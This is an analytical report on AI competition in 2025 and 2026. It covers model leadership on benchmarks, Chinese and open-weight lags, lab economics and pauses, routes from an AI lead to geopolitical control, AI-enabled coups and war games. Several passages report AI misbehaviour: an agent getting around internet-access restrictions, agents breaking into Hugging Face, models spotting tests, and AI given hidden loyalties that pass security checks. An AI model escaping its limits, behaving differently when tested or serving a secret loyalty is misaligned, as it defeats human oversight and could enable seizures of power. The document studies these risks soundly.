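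Public releases don't show everything a company has. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* describes how Altman paused less important projects and moved staff to OpenAI's main models after Gemini 3 Pro took the record in November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 23 days after Google's model, which is too short a time to develop a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI must have had most of it already.

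Test scores can also hide large differences between very good models. If one model fails 2 percent of the tasks in a test and another fails 1 percent, their scores differ by only one percentage point, even though the second fails half as often. Epoch's index reduces this problem by including harder tests, but can't remove it.

### Google's return

A company can fall behind for several rounds of competition and still recover. In early August 2026, Google's best score in Epoch's table was 154.6, almost eight points below the leader's and also below that of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI had passed 154.6 nearly eight months earlier.

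On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on another widely used ranking, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had led that index for most of the year. Carbon scored 59, one point more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A year earlier, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* had called a three-point lead on the same index the largest in a long time.

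OpenAI responded in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached only second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, made a small further gain on 18 November.

Anthropic predicted in its pitch deck that nobody would catch the leaders of 2025 and 2026. Google's return is evidence against this, and so is Anthropic's own rise, because it never held Epoch's record in 2025 but took it in 2026. The prediction looks more accurate about newcomers, since no fourth company had held the record by September 2026.

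Which company is ahead also depends on the task. Tom's Hardware reports that Carbon is worse at programming than Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's coding tool, and worse at knowledge work than models from xAI, Meta and Moonshot. Customers might reasonably choose one company's model to write a program and another's to write a financial report.

### How far behind are the followers?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Epoch AI once estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best models of any kind. Its later analysis, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index. Both estimates are probably too low, because companies with closed models don't always release their best ones, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

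Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This average is higher than the four-month estimate, even though the best open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese, because it includes the early years, when China was further behind. In Epoch's newer table, Kimi K2.5 reached a level in January 2026 that an American company had passed 173 days earlier. For Kimi K3 in July, the delay was 133 days. The best Chinese models of 2026 were thus four to six months behind when they came out, and the lag then grew until the next one.

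Other tests show a larger gap. In late October, Artificial Analysis changed its index to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. The scores of open Chinese models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. Chinese developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the new tasks may happen to suit expensive American models.

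### DeepSeek and the export controls

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of a follower that caught up cheaply. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023. His hedge fund had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before October 2022, when the United States banned the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, which complied with the ban because its connections to other chips were slower. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train a large model. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023.

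DeepSeek reported that the final training run of that model, V3, cost about $5.6 million in computing time. The figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 scores 139.7 in Epoch's newer table. Only OpenAI's o1 had passed that level, five weeks earlier. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

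DeepSeek didn't stay that close. Its V4-Pro model of April 2026 reached a level that GPT-5 had passed eight and a half months earlier, and Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had better models by then. So R1 was weak evidence that computing power no longer mattered. Liang had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in AI chip clusters and China had about 15 percent, according to Adam Segal's article *The AI Balance of Power* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Export controls are one reason for the gap, but they depend on politics. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H800.

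Chinese developers have therefore stayed within about half a year of the leaders with perhaps a fifth of the computing power. This is probably partly because advances spread through published papers and distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Anthropic has also tried to limit distillation, although it earns money from the customers who do it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) points out. Anthropic thus faces the choice between selling and hoarding that Christiano described.

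### Money, chips and customers

Even if technical leads are short, economic forces could leave only one company in the market. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the American national security think tank CNAS, examines this possibility. It finds meaningful concentration among the companies that supply chips and data centres and among those that develop models. It adds that concentration could increase if companies buy their suppliers or if suppliers invest in their customers.

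The main reason to expect a monopoly is that developing a model costs a great deal, however few people use it. Suppose development costs $10 billion a year, and ten million customers each pay $1,500 more than it costs to serve them. A single developer would have $15 billion left after serving its customers, and $5 billion after paying for development. If two developers split the market, each would have only $7.5 billion to cover development and would lose $2.5 billion, so one would probably leave.

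The main reason to doubt it is that customers can switch. If the two models are about equally good, each developer can gain customers by charging less, and the $1,500 margin shrinks for both. Many customers may also be satisfied with a cheap, "good enough" model, and CNAS considers it very uncertain how much of the market such models will take.

Prices fell during 2026. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it charged $10 for a million input tokens, the word fragments a model reads. That was less than half the price of its predecessor, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). Anthropic later cut the price to $8 for Fable 5.2, which made it cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, as Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports. OpenAI then set the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its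 smaller Sol model comes within half a point of Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. It also halved the price of a mid-tier model in October.

Anthropic's accounts, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a planned share sale, contain evidence for both sides. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Yet Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Computing and infrastructure cost it $10 billion, partly because it had to buy capacity at short notice, which costs much more than a multi-year contract. When chips are scarce, a company that suddenly does well can't cheaply turn its success into a larger lead.

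Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, under contracts that run as late as 2045. That is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Few newcomers could raise that much, which helps protect existing developers from new competitors. But a company with such large obligations would be in trouble if its customers left for an existing rival.

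Some customers have moved before. OpenAI's share of the business market fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 25 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose to 32 percent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). The article gives no source for these shares, but they match a survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. In the newer accounts, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This suggests that few large customers had left, though those who stayed may also be buying more from its rivals. Recent figures for OpenAI's revenue come from unnamed sources, so comparing the two companies would be unreliable.

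Having many users doesn't seem to have secured OpenAI's lead either. ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, which gave OpenAI far more data about ordinary use than Anthropic had. Anthropic still overtook OpenAI among businesses, mainly because Claude was good at programming.

Skilled staff are an even less secure advantage because they can leave. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The United States attracts the most talented AI researchers, but Segal notes that China trains nearly half of the world's best. American companies therefore depend partly on people who could choose to work elsewhere.

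### From the transformer to ChatGPT

A forecaster in 2017 would probably have expected Google to lead, because it had more money, computing power and AI researchers than any rival. That year eight of its researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer. Earlier language networks usually processed text one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words in a text together during training, so it makes much better use of chips that do many calculations at once. The researchers tested it mainly on translation, and Google let them publish the method for anyone to use.

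OpenAI was then a small non-profit laboratory. Within a year its researchers had trained a transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 books, and found that it could then learn other language tasks with little extra training. They kept enlarging the network, from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in the first version in 2018 to 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020, about 1,500 times as many.

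Donations couldn't pay for this growth. OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, but donors gave only about $130 million. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion and supplied the computing power.

Google used transformers in its search engine and built a capable chatbot called LaMDA, but it didn't release LaMDA to the public because its managers worried that false or offensive answers would damage the company's reputation. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat window for an improved version of GPT-3. OpenAI's staff considered it a research preview and didn't expect much from it. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and Google's management declared a "code red". Three years later, OpenAI declared its own "code red" because of competition from Google.

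### Resources, decisions and luck

Resources seem to have determined which companies could compete. Google was already rich, Microsoft paid for OpenAI's computing power, and Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic. But resources don't explain the order among rich companies. Google had led for only 39 days by September 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook, came within about one point of the record in July 2024. Nine months later its next large model was more than 11 points behind, although Meta had been buying enormous numbers of chips.

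Decisions explain more of the companies' ranking. Google chose to publish the transformer but not to release its chatbot. OpenAI chose to spend most of its resources on the idea that networks would keep improving as they grew larger, which many experts doubted. If Google's managers had been bolder in 2021, Google might have had the first popular chatbot.

Luck is harder to separate from decisions, because one company's decision can be another's luck. OpenAI earned its success with large networks, but it also benefited from Google's caution, which it did nothing to cause. The public's enthusiasm for ChatGPT was partly luck too, since the people who built the product didn't foresee that response. Liang's fund was lucky to have bought its chips before the ban, though he showed some foresight in wanting them. The transformer also happened to suit the available graphics chips, an example of what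 Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

Chance probably had less influence on whether anyone would build powerful language models. Researchers had been using attention, the transformer's central mechanism, since 2014, and several companies were training larger networks every year. As with the typewriter, somebody else would very likely have built such models, perhaps a year or two later.

### What happened to companies that held back

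Several AI developers have held back a model or paused their work, which allows a partial test of whether a small lead is decisive. If it were, a company that stopped even briefly should have lost its position for good.

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI started one a few months later by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic lost the chance to have the first popular chatbot, and OpenAI became much better known to the public. Yet less than two years later Anthropic held Epoch's record for the first time.

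In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which had found a large number of security flaws that the makers of the software didn't know about. According to CNAS, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of the danger and let only selected organisations use it. OpenAI, which already held the record among publicly available models, extended it that month with GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic took the record in June with Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but with safeguards. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to the filed figures, so withholding Mythos did it no obvious commercial harm.

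However, Anthropic had delayed only a sale, and it could keep using Mythos and training its successors. The safeguards on Fable 5 also make the public comparison less reliable, because an older model answers when a question seems dangerous. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw this happen in about 8 percent of its tasks.

OpenAI's pauses are a better test because they interrupted training. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI paused most work that let its most capable models use tools. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within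 the limits of its tasks.

Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index a month later, so a rival did overtake OpenAI during its pause. But the pause may not have been the reason, because Anthropic had already released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and that model scores one point more than GPT-6 Astra on the same index. OpenAI also lost little ground, since it was two points behind in October and had the second-best model in November.

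The rivals weren't moving as fast as they could either. Google gave Carbon to selected security companies first, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. A developer loses less by delaying a release when its competitors delay theirs too, as one would expect in a trust dilemma.

These cases suggest that a developer could pause for a few weeks in 2026 without falling hopelessly behind. They don't show that it could pause for a year, or that a few weeks would be safe once AI does most of the research. CNAS lists internal use as one way to profit from AI, alongside selling it to businesses, consumers and governments. If a developer's best model became more valuable as a researcher than as a product, the developer might stop selling it, and followers could no longer study its answers or compete for its customers.

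There are early signs of such a change. According to Denar, METR reported that internal models were making Anthropic's progress about twice as fast, though with many uncertainties. If only one company had that advantage, a three-month lead would grow within a year to 15 months of progress at the old pace. If its rivals got the same advantage three months later, they would still be three months behind, but the gap in capability would be twice as large. The second case seems closer to the situation in late 2026, because at least one rival is close to having the same advantage. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates as "high" in its ability to speed up AI development.

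## Strategic studies and war games on turning a lead into control

A developer that stopped selling its best model could use it to seek power over everyone else, as well as for research. A government that took over the developer could do the same. Most studies of this possibility discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, a lower bar than superintelligence.

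CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) starts from a world in which AGI exists or is close, and examines the rivalry between the United States and China in that world. It concludes that the first country to build AGI wouldn't automatically dominate. The country would have to put the AI to work on particular tasks, at a lower cost than other ways of doing them, and sometimes that might prove unworkable. These are the main routes from better AI to control, with the step on which each depends:

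| Route | What the leader would do | The step that has to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons | Design weapons that rivals can't match | Producing and fielding them before rivals respond |
| Cyberattack | Disable rivals' military systems | Reaching systems that are cut off from networks, and keeping them disabled |
| Defeat of nuclear deterrents | Destroy or intercept a rival's nuclear weapons | Stopping practically all of them at the first attempt |
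| Economic weight | Outgrow other countries or make them dependent | Turning wealth into obedience |
| Persuasion | Win over foreign leaders or publics | Moving most people in the same direction |
| Seizure of power at home | Replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI | Gaining control of force before anyone stops it |

### New weapons and cyberattacks

Aschenbrenner made the military case in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by comparing a future war with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had weapons and sensors perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and lost very few soldiers. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Modern War Institute quotes a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) in which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang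 suggest that the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

Both comparisons are weaker than they sound. Cortés needed tens of thousands of native allies, and the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more generally that even revolutionary weapons would leave several limits on what a powerful state can achieve politically by force.

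The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the weapons would arrive suddenly. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. He accepts that the first army to use AI well might seize some territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. But he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

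Fearon proposes countering cyberattacks by disconnecting the most important systems from outside networks much more thoroughly. He adds that disabling an enemy's communications usually works only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government. If neither side can be sure that its own systems are free of intruders, both may hesitate to start a complicated operation. But he warns that a country that could find every intruder in its own systems while shutting down its enemy's could gain a large advantage in the short run, though he doesn't know whether that is realistic.

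The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that even wars between countries with strong hackers have seen few very damaging cyberattacks. That is some comfort, but those hackers were human, and a superintelligent one might not have the same difficulties.

### Economic weight and persuasion

Fearon, like Winter-Levy, uses North Korea to show that wealth doesn't bring control over a nuclear-armed country. He adds that the United States has failed even to make North Korea give up its nuclear programme. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun a country like that unless another great power protected it.

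Economic pressure could work better on countries that depend on the leader's AI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Negele and colleagues fear that Europe will have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline. A supplier that could shut down much of Europe's economy by withholding its AI would have a great deal of influence over Europe. But the threat would be much weaker if Europe could buy equally good AI elsewhere, so the leader would need something close to a monopoly.

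Persuasion may be the hardest route to judge. CNAS lists influence over the global information environment among the ways AGI could shift power. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems are more persuasive than human experts. But Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could get huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and less willing to trust anyone. So an AI might win most individual arguments and still fail to unite a country behind a foreign power, especially if other AIs are arguing against it.

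### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Winter-Levy and a colleague told Rodriguez that AI's effect on nuclear deterrence matters more than its effect on the economy or conventional forces.

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could take away a country's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Sensor networks might find even the quietest submarines, swarms of drones the size of mice might sabotage missiles on the ground, and a far better missile defence might stop the rest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang raise similar possibilities.

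Fearon replies that a disarming attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together. The defender could also make the attack harder with decoys, hidden weapons and more mobile launchers. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarines can't follow. A perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb already smuggled into a city, and Ukraine has smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. It also wouldn't stop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has been developing.

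A hypothetical example shows why attackers need to be so good. Suppose the defender has ten missile submarines and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each. At least one submarine survives 40 percent of the time. If the attacker's chance rises to 99 percent, that falls to about 10 percent. If a surviving submarine then fires 100 warheads at a shield that has a 99 percent chance of stopping each, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. Even with both systems 99 percent effective, the attacker has about a 6 percent chance of losing a city.

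A reckless leader might accept 6 percent. More importantly, Fearon argues that the leader couldn't know whether the true figure was 6 percent or 60, because the first full test would be the war itself. He thinks AI would also have trouble estimating it, since there would be no real data to learn from.

He also compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army. A government about to lose its country will usually care more than one trying to take it.

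In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. An attacker has to prevent a launch on warning, find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading country. That country could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. With more accurate missiles, it could use smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might weaken the moral aversion that helped restrain the United States in the 1940s.

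The argument depends on how much each side has to spend to cancel out the other's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender goes broke first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, the defender would win easily. But Pimpale forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the richer side would then have the advantage.

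Even a tenfold cost reduction may be optimistic. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut production costs by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects some savings in production, because it includes office work and expensive testing, but doesn't count on better robots.

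Time may matter more than cost. Fearon assumes that a threatened country will notice the danger and respond, though he admits that how fast it responds would depend on politics and organisation. Sending submarines to sea or dispersing mobile launchers is quick, but building new submarines takes years. Fearon's case therefore looks convincing if a lead develops over a decade, but much less certain if it develops in months.

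His argument also applies only to the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and to allies whose protectors would really risk a nuclear war for them. A leader that could never conquer China or Russia might still gain control over many of the unprotected countries, much as Britain ruled India but not Germany.

### What if the rivals are only one level behind?

Most of these scenarios set advanced AI against today's armies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is the wrong comparison, because the leader's rivals will have advanced AI too. They imagine AI progressing through numbered capability levels. People who favour a race seem to expect that at some level, AI will let its owner overpower everyone with weaker AI, even a rival one level behind. But a level 30 AI that could easily defeat an army with today's AI might not easily defeat one with level 29 AI. To have that advantage, its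 owner might need the rival to be as far back as level 15.

They then give several reasons why so large a gap would be hard to open. If each advance takes more computing power and data than the last, the leader has to work harder than the followers. Followers can also train their models on the answers the leader's model gives. Rivals can steal the leader's model, though they would still need the skill to run and improve it. On a security scale from 1 to 5, experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop the best-resourced state hackers. Finally, a country that sees itself falling behind might sabotage the leader's data centres.

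CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. This advice would make no sense if CNAS thought that coming second meant permanent defeat.

Whether the argument holds in a fast takeoff depends on how long each level takes. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and needs a gap of 15 levels. It is only two levels ahead if each level takes two months, but it has the 15 it needs if each takes eight days.

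A takeoff could begin at the slower pace and speed up. If the first level takes 60 days and each later level takes a tenth less time than the one before, a four-month lead grows to 15 levels after about 19 months, with the leader at level 28 and its rival at level 13. But if every level takes at least two weeks, a four-month lead is always less than nine levels, so Ord's argument that generation times can't shrink forever is important here. Theft could also keep the lead small. A rival that always steals the newest model within a month would stay less than four levels behind even at eight days a level.

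The 15 levels are an illustration, and nobody knows how many a leader would need. The leader would also need time to turn designs into weapons. If that took a year, a rival four months behind could work out the same designs and start on countermeasures eight months before the leader's weapons were ready.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the objection about speed differently. A decisive strategic advantage requires some person or group to stay in control of the leading AI, and they think an intelligence explosion would make losing control more likely. This weakens the case for a human winner, but the AI itself could still be the single winner.

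### How rivals might try to stop a winner

Governments that fear a rival's decisive advantage may act before the rival gains it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this to produce a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, if one country seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would derail the project with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. No country would try to gain a decisive advantage because each would know that its rivals would respond this way.

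Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats could buy time but probably not stop AI for good. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country train powerful AI without an enormous data centre that others could find and attack. If AI also made projects much better at resisting hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only option left, and a government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was inside. The standoff also requires leaders on both sides to take superintelligence seriously already, because a government that considers it a fantasy won't understand why its rival is threatening its data centres.

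This disbelief might also prevent a war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless computing project. They think it might attack if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, since the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But Pimpale warns that sabotage works only before the most capable AI exists. By the time a government had its best reason to attack, it would therefore probably be too late for sabotage to work.

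Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, adds in another chapter of Fearon's volume that leaders' beliefs about the race matter more than the actual state of the technology. A country might attack because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to win. The country in the lead might also attack to keep its rivals from catching up. In the same volume, Miles Brundage prefers threats that enforce agreed safety standards, with inspectors keeping track of most of each country's computing power. Countries would then know in advance what could provoke an attack.

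Mueller later helped develop an alternative to both racing and sabotage. Under the strategy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter whatever AI-based weapons its rivals build, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower became less tempted to strike first once the other's forces could survive an attack.

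Rideout is a sensible bet if Fearon is right that countermeasures usually work. It would reduce the damage from coming second, and therefore the pressure to race. It offers less protection against a rival whose AI improves faster than anyone can build defences. Neither Rideout nor MAIM would stop a government from using AI against its own people.

### Seizing power inside a country

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group with advanced AI could seize power even in an established democracy, because the group would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

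A president or general could replace human staff with AI that is loyal to him alone. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to himself, so that military robots pass every security test and later join a coup. Or a few senior people in a company or government could keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

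Their proposed checks are meant to keep other people involved. AI companies should write and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, search the systems for hidden loyalties and give several independent bodies access to the most capable models. Governments should set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These rules are more likely to work if they exist before anyone wants to break them, because a leader who already commands a loyal AI army could ignore an auditor.

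Competition between AI companies doesn't rule out a coup, because the plotters have to overpower the other institutions of one country, not every other AI developer. Suppose three equally good companies each supply a third of an army's robots. If all the robots obey the president, having three suppliers doesn't prevent a coup by the president. If one company has given its robots a secret loyalty, the other two thirds of the army might stop them. But if that company wins the entire military contract, it controls the whole army with only a third of the AI market.

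The same applies to the exclusive use of AI. Five companies may be close together in capability, but a parliament or court without comparable AI could still be helpless against a government that has it. Competition would help most if the people who are supposed to restrain the government could use the competitors' systems.

All of this is a forecast, since no army can yet do without soldiers and nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty would survive years of testing and retraining. But a coup needs a much smaller lead than world domination does, and it could give one person the power a country had won. Fearon cites the paper when he argues that if AI gave its owner godlike powers, racing to get them would make little sense, because people couldn't trust even their own leaders with them.

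### When no human side wins

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could end in defeat by a rival, in war, or in humans losing control to the AI, as adherents of the extinction doctrine expect.

The problem starts in training, where developers reward an AI for its behaviour. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so developers can't be sure which goal they have created. An AI might behave well in tests but differently in use. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that current models can often tell when they are being tested. They also cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face as an example of systems knowingly breaking rules.

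None of this shows that a takeover is likely. Rendall and colleagues call the risk uncertain, and they quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review, which found that it is hard to be extremely confident in either direction. In a survey that year, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043, though an AI that seeks power could fail to get it.

A race makes the danger worse by leaving less time for safety research and making rivals less willing to share what they learn. It also leaves the decision to the least careful developer. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 40 percent.

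Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. This makes sense if the United States would slow down, which Rendall and colleagues doubt under the Trump administration. Using the lead for safety also leaves less of it for gaining control. If a leader that is four months ahead spends three of them making its AI safe, it has one month left to turn its AI into power over its rivals. At eight days a level, its advantage falls from 15 levels to fewer than four.

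People could also lose control without any AI rebelling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this happening gradually, as each company or ministry hands more decisions to AI because its competitors are doing so. Even if every AI does what its owner asks, people as a whole could end up with little influence over what happens, with no winner among either people or AIs.

### What happened in the war games

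Since nobody has experienced such a crisis, some researchers ask people to act one out. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put participants in a meeting with a simulated National Security Advisor. They hear about an emergency, discuss options from their staffs and recommend what the American president should do.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

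The participants struggled to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who already expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Many participants also recommended investing in AI and relaxing energy regulations.

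This resembles the race models, in which a government's choice depends on how much it thinks the winner gets. The exercise also shows that people with the same briefing can disagree about how much the winner gets, and that some of the evidence may come from a company with something to gain.

Intelligence Rising is a longer game with competing sides. Teams play leading AI companies and governments, such as the United States and China. Over several rounds, they decide which technologies to develop, how much to spend on safety and how to deal with the other teams, and facilitators work out the consequences. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on 43 games played over four years. Teams often slid into a race, even though good outcomes usually required cooperation. International agreements were common but often fragile, and governments and companies in the same country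 frequently wanted different things. Cybersecurity was repeatedly important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

These games can reveal options that planners overlooked and show how people reason under pressure. They are poor evidence about whether a lead in AI would bring control, because the designers decide what the technology can do, including whether it is transformative. The participants in Two Moonshots all played advisers to the American president, so they couldn't discover how Chinese leaders would respond. Players in any game also know that nobody will die if they take risks.

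The 43 runs of Intelligence Rising shared designers and many assumptions, so a race in most of them wouldn't mean that a real race is equally likely. The findings are also mainly the facilitators' impressions. The split among Two Moonshots participants, which followed their beliefs about first-mover advantage, is more informative because it came from the participants themselves.

### What would the winner have won?

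Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins doesn't explain how a lead in AI would bring victory. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report by Andrew Lohn, divides the path to victory into four stages. A country has to develop the AI, deploy it, gain a particular competitive advantage from it and then turn that advantage into something worth having, such as profit or success in a war. If each stage had an 80 percent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the country would have a 41 percent chance of completing all four.

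Lohn examined eight types of competitive advantage with examples from fields such as chess, sport, finance and cybersecurity. He expects AI to be decisive in some cases, but in others the advantage could be substantial but not decisive, negligible, or even harmful. Adversaries can take countermeasures, and a shortage of something other than AI can hold the leader back. He also thinks the leader's superiority may often be too small or too brief to decide much.

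The last stage requires what Lohn calls a theory of victory, an explanation of how an advantage leads to success despite the opponent's resistance. He describes six, including dominance, denial and cooperation. Under dominance, the stronger side imposes its will on a weaker side that can do little about it. Lohn says this has been the main American approach to AI, both among companies and in foreign policy. Denial only requires stopping an opponent from achieving its goals, for example with export controls on chips. Under cooperation, several countries might share the supply chain and the rewards.

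Only dominance resembles the popular picture of one winner who controls the rest. The United States could succeed at denial without controlling China, if China remained unable to dominate anyone. Cooperation could succeed with several winners.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to use AI in national security, to spread it through the economy while managing the disruption, and to shape the technology other countries adopt. These races can have different winners. An American company might build the best model while Chinese factories make better use of a slightly worse one and most of the world runs on cheap Chinese AI.
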